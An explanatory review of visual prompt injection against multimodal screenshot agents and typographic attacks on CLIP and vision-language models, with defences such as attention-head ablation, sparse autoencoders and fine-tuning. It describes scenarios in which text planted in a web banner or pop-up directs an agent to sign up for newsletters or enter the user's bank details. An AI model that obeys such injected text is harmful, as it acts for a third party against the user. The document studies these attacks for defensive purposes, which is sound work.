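# Cross-modal features and visual prompt injection in multimodal agents

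## How multimodal agents see a screen and receive instructions

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images and text and carries out tasks with software. It runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which processes both kinds of input and produces text, including commands for the agent. A screenshot agent is a multimodal agent that receives screenshots of a computer and operates it with clicks, keystrokes or commands.

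Suppose a user asks a screenshot agent to find the cheapest electric kettle in three online shops. The owner of one shop has added a line to the page's banner asking AI assistants to sign up for the newsletter before they do anything else. The banner, the product name and the price all reach the model in one picture, so the agent can't find the price without processing that picture. If the agent signs up, the shop owner has used words in an image to make it do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this visual prompt injection, and the same method might make an agent buy something or reveal a password.

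### From screenshot to click

The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool* page describes for developers who let the company's Claude models operate a desktop. The developer's application sends Claude the user's request and a list of possible actions. Claude, which only produces text, replies by requesting one or more of them, such as taking a screenshot. The application carries out the action and sends back the picture. Claude might then request a left click at position (512, 742), counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The application performs the click, and the loop continues until a reply requests no action.

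Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop, in which the model receives a prompt and a screenshot and returns a click, scroll or keystroke. OpenAI offers developers a second method, which it recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. In this method, the model writes a short program that operates the screen, so a single reply can contain a series of actions.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, a paper on detecting injected instructions, write one turn of the loop as

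$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, $h_t$ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, $x_t$ is the current screenshot, $\pi$ is the model and $a_t$ is the next action. The shop owner can change only $x_t$, but that still gives them a good deal of influence. Each screenshot joins the history, so a banner from step three is normally still among the inputs at step four. The screen also supplies most of what the model takes in during a long task, and strangers wrote much of that content. The request about the kettle comes to perhaps twenty tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes), while Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800.

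### From pixels to the language model

The model first cuts the picture into small squares, or patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision* page, current Claude models use blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and count each block as one visual token. A full-HD screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels is divided into 69 columns and 39 rows, which makes 2,691 tokens. A banner of 728 by 90 pixels would cover a little over a hundred of them.

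An open model is a better guide to the later stages. Meta released one in October 2026 for agents that run on consumer hardware, and its technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), gives the dimensions. The model divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Its image encoder, the part of a VLM that turns image patches into vectors, has 50 layers and produces a vector of 1,536 numbers for each patch. The model then merges each two-by-two group of patches into one visual token, leaving 256. A small adapter network and a projection convert each token into a vector of 6,656 numbers, the same length as the vectors that represent words. The language model then processes these vectors through its 52 layers. Muse Glimmer scores 65.9 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, so these dimensions describe a working screenshot agent.

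After the projection, image and text form a single sequence. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes it as $H^0 = (v_1, \ldots, v_{N_V}, t_1, \ldots, t_{N_T})$, where the image vectors $v$ are followed by the vectors $t$ of the typed instruction. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". The same layers then process the banner, the price and the user's request, and mix information between them. Finally, the model generates its output one token at a time until it has written out a click and its coordinates.

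The model may well be able to tell from a vector's position and values whether the vector came from an image or typed text, but the design doesn't force the model to treat the two differently.

### CLIP, and why anyone expects shared features

Many image encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, and its training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet. In each training step they took a batch of $N$ pairs and computed the similarity $s_{ij}$ (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of every image $i$ with every caption $j$. Training pushes up the $N$ similarities of the true pairs and pushes down the other $N^2 - N$.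 For the images, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\kappa s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\kappa s_{ij}}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale that the model learns. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$. A mirror-image term picks the right image for each caption, and the total loss is the average of the two. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step contained over a billion wrong pairings.

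A photograph of a kettle and the words "a kettle" thus end up close together. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP also learned optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of pictured text into characters, presumably because captions often repeat the words on a sign or label.

CLIP-style training of the image encoder doesn't guarantee that a VLM will represent pictured and typed words alike. CLIP's loss compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption, whereas a VLM takes a vector for every patch and replaces CLIP's text encoder with a language model. The language model has to learn any features it shares between images and text mostly in its own later training.

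### Where the image vectors enter

Muse Glimmer, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 feed all image vectors in at the input. LLaVA-1.5 is an older research model that *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as a direct bridge from a CLIP encoder to a language model.

Other models feed in image vectors at several depths. In *Flamingo* (2022), researchers at DeepMind froze a trained language model and inserted new layers between some of the old ones, where text positions draw information from the image vectors through a gate. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, explains that the gates leave the language model unchanged at the start of training and that the model learns how far to open each one. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, feeds in image vectors both at the input and at deeper layers. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model takes image vectors at the input,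 then adds further vectors from three levels of the image encoder at the first three layers of the language model. The design builds on a 2024 model called DeepStack.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rely on the image features that enter at the input or those that enter at the deeper layers. The researchers gave the two entries different versions of the same photograph, with one object recoloured from red to blue for one entry only, and asked the model for the object's colour. When only the input received the blue version, the two Qwen3-VL models at the centre of the study changed 65 to 74 percent of their answers; when only the deeper layers received it, they changed none. The original DeepStack changed 5 percent of its answers when only the input received the blue version and 63 percent when only the deeper layers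 did. The test covered only colours, so it doesn't show which entry carries written words. It does show that defenders can't tell from an architecture diagram where to intervene and have to measure it for each model.

A few models have no separate image encoder in which to look for the representation of a written word. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained such models alongside conventional ones and found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work. They expect encoder-free models to catch up late with conventional ones on screens and text in images, which a screenshot agent needs most. Some encoder-free models are nevertheless public, including Gemma 4 12B (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026).

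### Terms for the inside of a model

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and position. When Muse Glimmer processes the kettle page, the 6,656 numbers at layer 20 for the patch with the price are one activation.

A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable concept. For example, a model might have a feature for money, and its activations move in that direction whenever a price appears. The feature is cross-modal if it responds to both a price tag in a photograph and the typed word "price".

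A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes how Joseph and colleagues used SAEs in 2025 to find and then suppress the features in CLIP that respond to written text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. A researcher could train one to distinguish screenshots that contain an injected instruction from clean ones. A good score would show that the activations contain this information, though the model might not use it.

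An attention head is a unit that copies information from some positions in the input to others. For example, one head might copy the price from the patch that shows it to the position where the model is writing its answer.

Ablation means switching off a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. Steinberg and Gal switched off the 93 attention heads, out of 720, that attended most selectively to text in pictures. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points when they switched off 93 randomly chosen heads.

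### Three attacks that use text in images

Much of the literature runs three attacks together. They differ in who attacks whom.

| Attack | Attacker | Target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic attack | Anyone who can put readable text into the picture | The model's judgement of the picture | The model misjudges what the image shows |
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's safety training | The model complies with a request that its training taught it to refuse |
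| Visual prompt injection | A third party | The user | The model follows the third party's instruction instead of the user's |

A sticker reading "toaster" on the kettle contains no instruction, but it is a typographic attack if the model then reports a toaster. A user who uploads a photo of a forbidden request, hoping the model will be less likely to refuse it than if it were typed, is attempting a jailbreak. The newsletter banner is a visual prompt injection.

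Terms vary between papers. Steinberg and Gal call instructions in images "typographic prompt injections". In *VPI-Bench*, a set of test cases for agents, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) classify prompts that users craft to get past safeguards as "direct" prompt injection, but their own tests cover attacks by third parties. In their running example, a user asks for glasses at the lowest price, and a pop-up on the shop's page contains instructions for the agent to look for bank details on the user's computer and enter them in a form. The attacker needs only their own shop page or an email, and doesn't have to break into anything or know which model is running.

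Even within one kind of attack, success can be defined in more than one way. Cao and colleagues count the cases in which an agent starts on the attacker's task separately from those in which it finishes. An agent that opens the newsletter form and then gets stuck has attempted the task but not completed it. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

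Acting on words in a picture is not a fault in itself. In *Best practices for using vision with Claude*, Albert (2024) shows Claude a drawing of a circle with a question about its area written in it, and no typed text. Claude works out the answer, as the user wanted. The same behaviour on the kettle page would serve the shop owner. The two cases differ in who wrote the words, which the pixels don't reliably show.

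### Readable words and perturbations

The attacks described so far use text that a person could read. A perturbation attack needs no readable words because the attacker uses optimisation to adjust an image's pixels until the model produces the desired output. The changes are often too small for a person to notice, and the method can be used for either a jailbreak or an injection. Du, Fang and colleagues allow for both readable text and perturbations in *SnapGuard*, where the attacker may be a seller uploading a product photo or the owner of the whole site.

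This distinction matters for any explanation based on shared features. A written banner presumably works because the model can read, so interfering with reading should weaken the attack. A perturbation might push the activations in the same direction without the model reading anything, or it might work in some other way. A filter that extracts text from a screenshot and searches it for commands could catch the banner but would find no commands in the perturbed photo.

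### Four claims to test

That visual prompt injection happens is not in dispute. Anthropic itself warns developers that instructions on webpages or in images "might override your instructions". Whether features shared by images and text are the reason is a separate matter, and it comes down to four claims:

1. Images and text share features.
2. Words in images activate those features.
3. The model then treats those words as instructions.
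4. Acting on the features stops the attack.

Each can fail even if the ones above it hold. A model may have a feature for kettles that responds to photographs and typed text, but weakly or not at all to the word "kettle" painted on a wall. Researchers can check this by showing the model a photograph of a kettle, the typed word, and an image of the word, then comparing the feature's activations.

An agent can also read text on a screen without obeying it. For example, it may mention the banner to the user and carry on comparing prices. To show that shared features cause the agent to treat the words as an instruction, an experiment has to change those features and show that the behaviour changes as a result. A high attack success rate can't show this on its own, because different processes inside the model could produce the same rate.

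The claim that ablating a feature stops attacks matters most to defenders, and it needs the most evidence. The attack may still succeed in another way. Ablation may also damage abilities the agent needs, so an agent that can no longer read the banner may also be unable to read the price of the kettle.

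## Written labels that override what an image shows

Researchers first studied how words in an image affect image classifiers, which only name the object in a photograph and take no action. The text in the photograph is a false label rather than an instruction. These experiments therefore isolate the question of whether a written word can override what the rest of the picture shows.

### The apple and the iPod

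In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons (the individual numbers that make up an activation) in CLIP's image encoder. Some neurons responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. Goh and Michael Petrov found the first one, which responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responded to money. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that dollar signs in a picture of a poodle activated this neuron and that CLIP then classified the dog as a piggy bank.

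Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford proposed attacking it with written words. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives CLIP's scores for a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times as 95.5 percent for iPod and 0.2 percent for meerkat.

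Chelsea Voss, another member of the team, confirmed the attack in two settings. In zero-shot classification, CLIP compares the image's vector $f(x)$ with the vector $g(c)$ of a caption for each possible label $c$, and picks the closest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \cos\big(f(x),\, g(c)\big)$$

In the other setting, a linear probe classified the image vectors without using captions. The attack also worked there, so the note must change the image vector itself.

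The photograph, the drawing and the written name all reached these neurons as pixels, not as typed text, so the neurons are not yet evidence of cross-modal features. They do show that the image encoder represents a thing and an image of its name in partly the same way. OpenAI's announcement of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) noted that images of text can often control the neurons. To show which parts of the encoder cause the misclassification, researchers had to switch parts off, which they did later.

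### Why CLIP's training invites the mistake

CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for a picture out of thousands, using any evidence in the picture. A photograph of a shampoo bottle often has the word "shampoo" both in its caption and on the bottle. Matching the two words is an easy way to find the right caption, and probably more reliable than recognising the bottle by its shape. The loss doesn't distinguish between a word that names the object it is attached to and one that just happens to be nearby. In pictures from the internet, written words seldom conflict with the objects they appear on, so a model that relies on them does nearly as well in training and fails only when someone puts the wrong label on something. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave the same general explanation, that training on images and text together makes CLIP vulnerable.

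The test format also contributes to the error, because a classifier that has to choose between "apple" and "iPod" cannot answer "an apple with a note on it". Soon after the paper appeared, users found that captions describing the whole scene, including the note, made the error much rarer, so the image vector evidently still encodes the apple.

### Measuring the effect on real photographs

In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022), Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau learned a projection, a matrix that maps CLIP's image vector onto directions that contain little information about written text. According to Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, this work showed that visual and written content can be separated, but didn't locate the parts of the encoder responsible. The 2022 paper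 also gave later researchers a test set of 180 photographs of objects with sticky notes on them, though it covers only 20 objects and eight words.

*SCAM* (2025) introduced a larger dataset of 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 different words. Nine people photographed household objects, shop goods and traffic signs, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers then made two more versions of every photograph. In the first, they painted over the note in its own colour, and in the second, they put the word back in a digital font. Any difference in accuracy between versions must come from the writing, because the scene is otherwise the same.

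In the journal version of *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested 99 CLIP-type encoders. Each encoder chose between two labels, the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50 percent. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and digital text by 36. Larger notes did more damage. One of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders fell from 99.2 to 33.9 percent, choosing the written word over the object in about two photographs out of three. An encoder trained with SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP's method, still scored 81.4 percent.

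The same tests can help check the training-data explanation, because the OpenCLIP project has trained one architecture on many collections of captioned images. Accuracy under attack ranged from 68 to 92 percent depending on the collection. A model trained on a large pool of web images scored 88.7 percent, while one trained only on the pairs from that pool that an original CLIP encoder rated as good matches scored 71.2 percent. This filter presumably favours photographs that contain their own captions as text, which would train the new model to rely on written text as the original does. But the filtered data may simply have made the model better at reading text, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

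Smaller patches also lowered the score. With the same training data, a ViT-B encoder (the smallest of the standard sizes) scored 74.7 percent with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and 69.2 percent with patches of 16 by 16, probably because smaller patches make letters easier to tell apart. Screenshot agents need fine detail to read small print, so smaller patches may help them read but also make them easier to fool with false labels.

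### Larger vision-language models

Later work moved the attack from encoders to complete VLMs. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), by Qraitem and colleagues, counts an attack as successful when the model answers with the written class instead of the visible one. The researchers tested GPT-4V and three open models, using random class names and misleading text the models generated themselves. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), by Cheng and colleagues, tested four open models and found that the more powerful ones were harder to distract but still vulnerable.

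Westerhoff and colleagues put the SCAM photographs to larger models as a multiple-choice question with two options. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
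| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The newest model in the table dates from May 2025, so the table shows a trend better than it shows how current models perform. Models with larger language models mostly did better, but Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3 are exceptions. The 4B version of Gemma 3 (58.1 percent) beat the 12B version.

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the VLM inherits its weakness from the image encoder, but their results only partly support this. The LLaVA models all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9 percent on its own, yet the 34B version reached 84.9 percent. Giving LLaVA an encoder that had done better on SCAM brought no clear gain in robustness and lowered overall performance. Much seems to depend on how the language model handles the written word after the encoder has passed it on.

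That would also explain why the wording of a prompt can help. Cheng, Xiao and Xu (2024) reported that more informative prompts can alleviate typographic attacks. One such method is to ask the model to reason about the visible content before it answers. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) retested this method on six open VLMs with multiple-choice questions about objects. Accuracy under attack rose in four of them, in one case from 59.2 to 73.8 percent. It fell in the other two, including Qwen3-VL, where it went from 72.4 to 64.0 percent.

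The choice of word also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) attacked whole sets of images without using any word twice, since repetition would make the attack easier to spot. They matched words to images by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, which raised the success rate on CLIP by 21 percent over random choice. The matched words also worked against InstructBLIP, a larger VLM. Waseda and colleagues similarly found that "fire hydrant" misled models about a traffic sign more often than a less closely related word did.

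A fire hydrant is easier to confuse with a traffic sign even without a written label, so a weak influence from the label might be enough to change the answer. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model processes the word's meaning, as an explanation by shared features would require. *Textural or Textual*, a 2025 study, addresses this with pairs of words that mean the same but look different, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. It found that information about meaning and appearance competes in the early layers.

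### How Dyslexify finds and removes the reading heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to find and switch off the parts of CLIP that carry written words into its classification. They worked with five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Alongside the patch vectors, each encoder processes an extra vector called the summary token (cls token). Attention heads copy information from the patches into this token layer by layer, and CLIP derives its vector for the whole image from the result.

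The researchers first tested at which layers written words become readable. They took photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and added the name of a wrong class at a random place in each. They then trained two linear probes on the summary token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the layers, while word accuracy stayed low at first, climbed steeply in the second half and ended above 99 percent in all models. The gains came at the attention layers, which suggested that attention heads were responsible.

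Next they scored every head by how much of its attention went to text. They added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so that they knew which patches contained writing, and computed

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the summary token. The fraction is the share of that attention that falls on the writing. In ViT-B only a few heads stood out, all of them in the second half of the encoder, and the word probe's accuracy began its steep climb just after them.

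A high score doesn't prove that a head does any harm, so the last step was a search by trial. Starting from the highest score, the procedure ablates one head at a time and measures accuracy on attacked and clean images. It skips a head whose removal doesn't help against the attack, and stops when removing the next one would cost a full percentage point on clean images, or after too many skips in a row. If $C$ is the set of chosen heads, the summary token's update at layer $\ell$ becomes

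$$s_{\ell+1} = z_\ell + \sum_{h \notin C} H_{h}(z_\ell)$$

where $z_\ell$ is the summary token just before the attention step and $H_h$ is the contribution of head $h$. The patch vectors still receive everything they received before. In ViT-B the search chose 8 heads out of 144, and in no model did it choose more than about a tenth.

The researchers also manipulated how much attention the chosen heads put on the summary token itself. The attack weakened as they increased this attention, which leaves less for the patches, and grew stronger as they reduced it. This is good causal evidence that the chosen heads carry the written word into the classification.

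On the attacked ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points (from 46.7 to 68.8 percent in ViT-G, for example). On three sets of mostly real photographs with sticky notes, it rose by 9 to 31 points. Clean ImageNet accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction, and the largest loss on any clean test was 1.7 points, on telling aircraft models apart. The method also suits a medical model that classifies skin lesions, because that model doesn't need to read text. Misleading text had cut its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and ablation raised it back to 81.4 percent.

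Editing the encoders made them worse at reading. Their scores on a word-recognition test fell by between 8 and 30 points, with ViT-L dropping from about 66 to 36 percent on the easier version.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a much cruder defence, which ran a text detector over each image and blurred whatever it found. On the attacked ImageNet photographs, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five encoders (79.6 percent against 68.8 for ViT-G), with almost no loss on clean images. Blurring takes extra computation for every image, whereas Dyslexify takes none once someone has chosen the heads. For a defender who cares mainly about accuracy, though, blurring is the better choice so far.

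Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker. They argue that this isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise the choice of a written word. But an attacker could adapt without gradients by trying different words, fonts, sizes and positions and keeping whatever still works. The reported results don't show how accurate the model would remain under such an attack.

### Choosing heads without labelled images

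Dyslexify's search needs labelled images and a new evaluation for each head it tries. Two 2026 papers from one University of Virginia group avoid this. The first, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026), needs neither labels nor training. Its method is motivated by a weakness in Dyslexify's score, since a head can attend to text without copying any information about the words.

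The researchers therefore probe each head with random directions. For a direction $u$, let $V_j$ be how strongly the information at patch $j$ points along $u$, and let $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$ be the total that the head passes on. The effect on $F$ of slightly raising the attention score $s_j$ for patch $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

This value is large only if the head already attends to the patch and the patch carries more of $u$ than average. The researchers compare the positive values on patches with text against those on all other patches, and average over many random directions. Heads well above the average for their layer count as reading heads. Random directions work because a head's output has few dimensions, so with many directions, some will lie close to one that matters. The selection used 1,280 unlabelled images and took less than a minute per encoder.

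The group's other paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, uses no labels but does require training. It trains a sparse transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a later activation instead of rebuilding its input, with a separate part for each head. One of its two scores measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that look alike, whereas a feature for lettering responds to pictures with little in common except the letters. The method suppresses heads that have many features of the lettering kind.

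The table gives average accuracy over five encoders. The attacked sets are RTA-100 (1,000 images), Materzyńska's photographs, and PAINT, another small set of sticky-note images.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify, as Liu and colleagues tested it | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Dyslexify, as Hufe and colleagues reported it | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
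| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Transcoder, scored by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Transcoder, scored by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

Both methods beat Dyslexify on most of these tests. More surprisingly, the trained transcoder does only slightly better than random directions. The row for random directions comes from a separate paper, whose undefended encoders scored about six points higher on Materzyńska's photographs, so small differences in that column mean little.

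The transcoder paper also adds a gate that suppresses a head only when its output is stronger than usual for images without text. This brings the loss on clean images close to zero while keeping most of the robustness. The gate would do little for a screenshot agent, because almost every screenshot contains text and the gate would presumably suppress the reading heads all the time.

It is less clear how the SAE method of Joseph and colleagues compares with the head-based methods. Liu and colleagues did not test it because they lacked the code, but they put its result at about the level of Defense-Prefix, an older method that learns an extra token to place before the class name and averages 63.6 percent on RTA-100.

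All these figures are for CLIP only. Most VLMs use the patch vectors, which Dyslexify doesn't change, and Hufe and colleagues name this as a limitation. In the paper on random directions, Liu and colleagues ablated the chosen heads for every patch in the image encoders of seven VLMs. Accuracy on attacked object questions rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the three Qwen3-VL models and by 1.5 to 1.7 in two Gemma 3 models, but barely rose in two InternVL3.5 models. These gains are small compared with the 8 to 36 points that the same method added in CLIP, although the abstract calls them substantial.

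### A screenshot agent has to read

The main objection to all of this is that an agent that can't read the screen is useless. An encoder that no longer passed on the banner's words wouldn't pass on the kettle's price either. Hufe and colleagues agree, and recommend their edited models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

Waseda and colleagues criticize benchmarks that ask only about objects, because a model can do well on them by ignoring text. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, asks two kinds of question about the same photograph, one about an object and one about something written in the scene, each with and without a misleading word added. In one example, the researchers added the word "dell" to a photograph of a computer monitor labelled "iMac". When asked for the monitor's name, a model has to read "iMac" and ignore "dell".

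They then fine-tuned six VLMs in two ways, with 16,000 examples each. One version saw only object questions with misleading words, which teaches it to ignore text. The other saw a balanced mixture of object and reading questions. The results for Qwen3-VL show the difference:

| Version of Qwen3-VL | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
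| Prompted to reason about the visible content | 64.0% | 72.1% | 70.3% |
| Trained to ignore text | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| Trained on both kinds of question | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training LLaVA-1.5 13B on object questions alone lowered its reading score on clean images from 54.5 to 15.3 percent, while training on the mixture left it at 53.2 percent. So a model doesn't have to lose its ability to read to become more robust, at least on this kind of test.

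A further experiment on two of the models helps explain why edits to the image encoder do so little for VLMs. When the researchers trained only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy on object questions about attacked images fell from 65.9 to 62.3 percent. Training only the language model raised accuracy to 98.5 percent and left the model's ability to read text nearly intact. Whether a VLM uses a written word seems to depend mostly on its language model, which, unlike the image encoder, receives the question.

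The near-perfect scores call for some caution because the misleading word in the multiple-choice questions is always one of the wrong options. A model could learn to rule out whichever option is printed on the photograph. This could explain why Qwen2.5-VL, after training to ignore text, scored higher on the hardest attacks (99.7 percent) than on clean images (98.4 percent). The training and test images also come from the same procedure, so an attacker who places text differently might do better.

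*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead gives the image encoder its own instruction. The encoder represents the written word when the instruction is to attend to text, and becomes more robust to misleading labels when the instruction is to ignore it. This lets the encoder take the question into account, but an agent would have to choose the right kind of instruction for a page before encoding it.

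For the kettle task, neither kind does, because the agent has to read the price and ignore the banner, and both are text on the same screen. The "iMac" question comes closest, since it also requires a model to choose between two pieces of text. But the misleading word there, "dell", is only a wrong answer to the user's question, while the banner presents a different task. RIO-Bench covers only question answering, so it doesn't test whether a model that has learned to ignore "dell" would also ignore the banner.

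## Whether images and text share internal features

The first of the four claims is that images and text share features. The CLIP neuron for Spider-Man doesn't settle this claim, because the neuron only receives images. To test the claim, researchers need a list of a model's features and a way to tell what activates each one. Most get the list from a sparse autoencoder.

### How an SAE finds features

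Suppose a VLM computes an activation $h$ for one patch of the kettle page. The activation mixes everything the model represents about that patch, perhaps a kettle, polished steel and a white background. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the equations that a common design, the Top-K SAE, uses to split it into features:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

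Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ corresponds to one feature and is used to measure how strongly the activation points along that row. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of at most $K$ directions plus a constant vector $b$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2$.

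An SAE's training objective doesn't specify what each feature should represent, so researchers work that out after training from the inputs that activate the feature most. The objective also doesn't directly reward using the same feature for a photograph of a kettle and the word "kettle", so an SAE will do this only if it helps reconstruct the activations.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, introduced a modality score, the share of a feature's activity that comes from images. For feature $i$ it is

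$$M_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, and a score of 0 means only text does. A feature with an average activation of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.75.

The score doesn't measure whether a feature has the same meaning in images and text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) mentions a feature that responds to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Such a feature could score 0.5 without being cross-modal in any useful sense.

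### Claude features that respond to both

The best-known evidence for shared features comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used only activations from text, yet some features also responded to images. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to photographs of it. Others did the same for tourist attractions, transport infrastructure and brain science. In its announcement, Anthropic said that features for cities, people and chemical elements responded to images of them and to their names in many languages.

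This evidence is stronger because the SAE was trained only on text, so its directions can't have been fitted to images. If a photograph of the bridge activates one of those directions, the model itself must represent the photograph partly along it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that some features respond to both text and images, but not how common they are, and they could be a small share of the total. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model grade how well each feature's description fitted about 1,000 of its activations, but those activations came from the SAE's training text, so the evidence for images rests on chosen examples. The paper also reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing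 to do with the bridge. A feature's weak response to an image is therefore poor evidence that the model has recognised what the feature is named for.

In a later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar found a feature for eyes. It responded to prose about eyes in several languages, to the eyes in a face made of keyboard characters, and to the eyes in a face written as SVG code, a format that describes shapes in text. An @ sign activated the feature only after the lines before it had outlined a head. When the researchers turned down a feature for saying "smile", the model drew both the SVG face and the keyboard face frowning.

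Anthropic calls these features cross-modal, but the experiment used only text inputs and no image encoder. It shows that a language model can connect very different forms of a concept to one feature, as it would also have to do with words in a screenshot. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary. Features linked to what the model was about to write were better for steering it than those that responded to the input, so the feature that responds to a command may not be the best one to edit to stop an attack.

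### Most features in the joint space belong to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues counted features, rather than picking examples, in CLIP, two versions of SigLIP, and AIMv2, a model trained by a different method. Each model turns a whole image or caption into one vector in a joint space. The researchers trained SAEs on 600,000 of these vectors from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. In all four models, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1. When features were weighted by their average activation, those that respond to only one modality accounted for almost all the weight.

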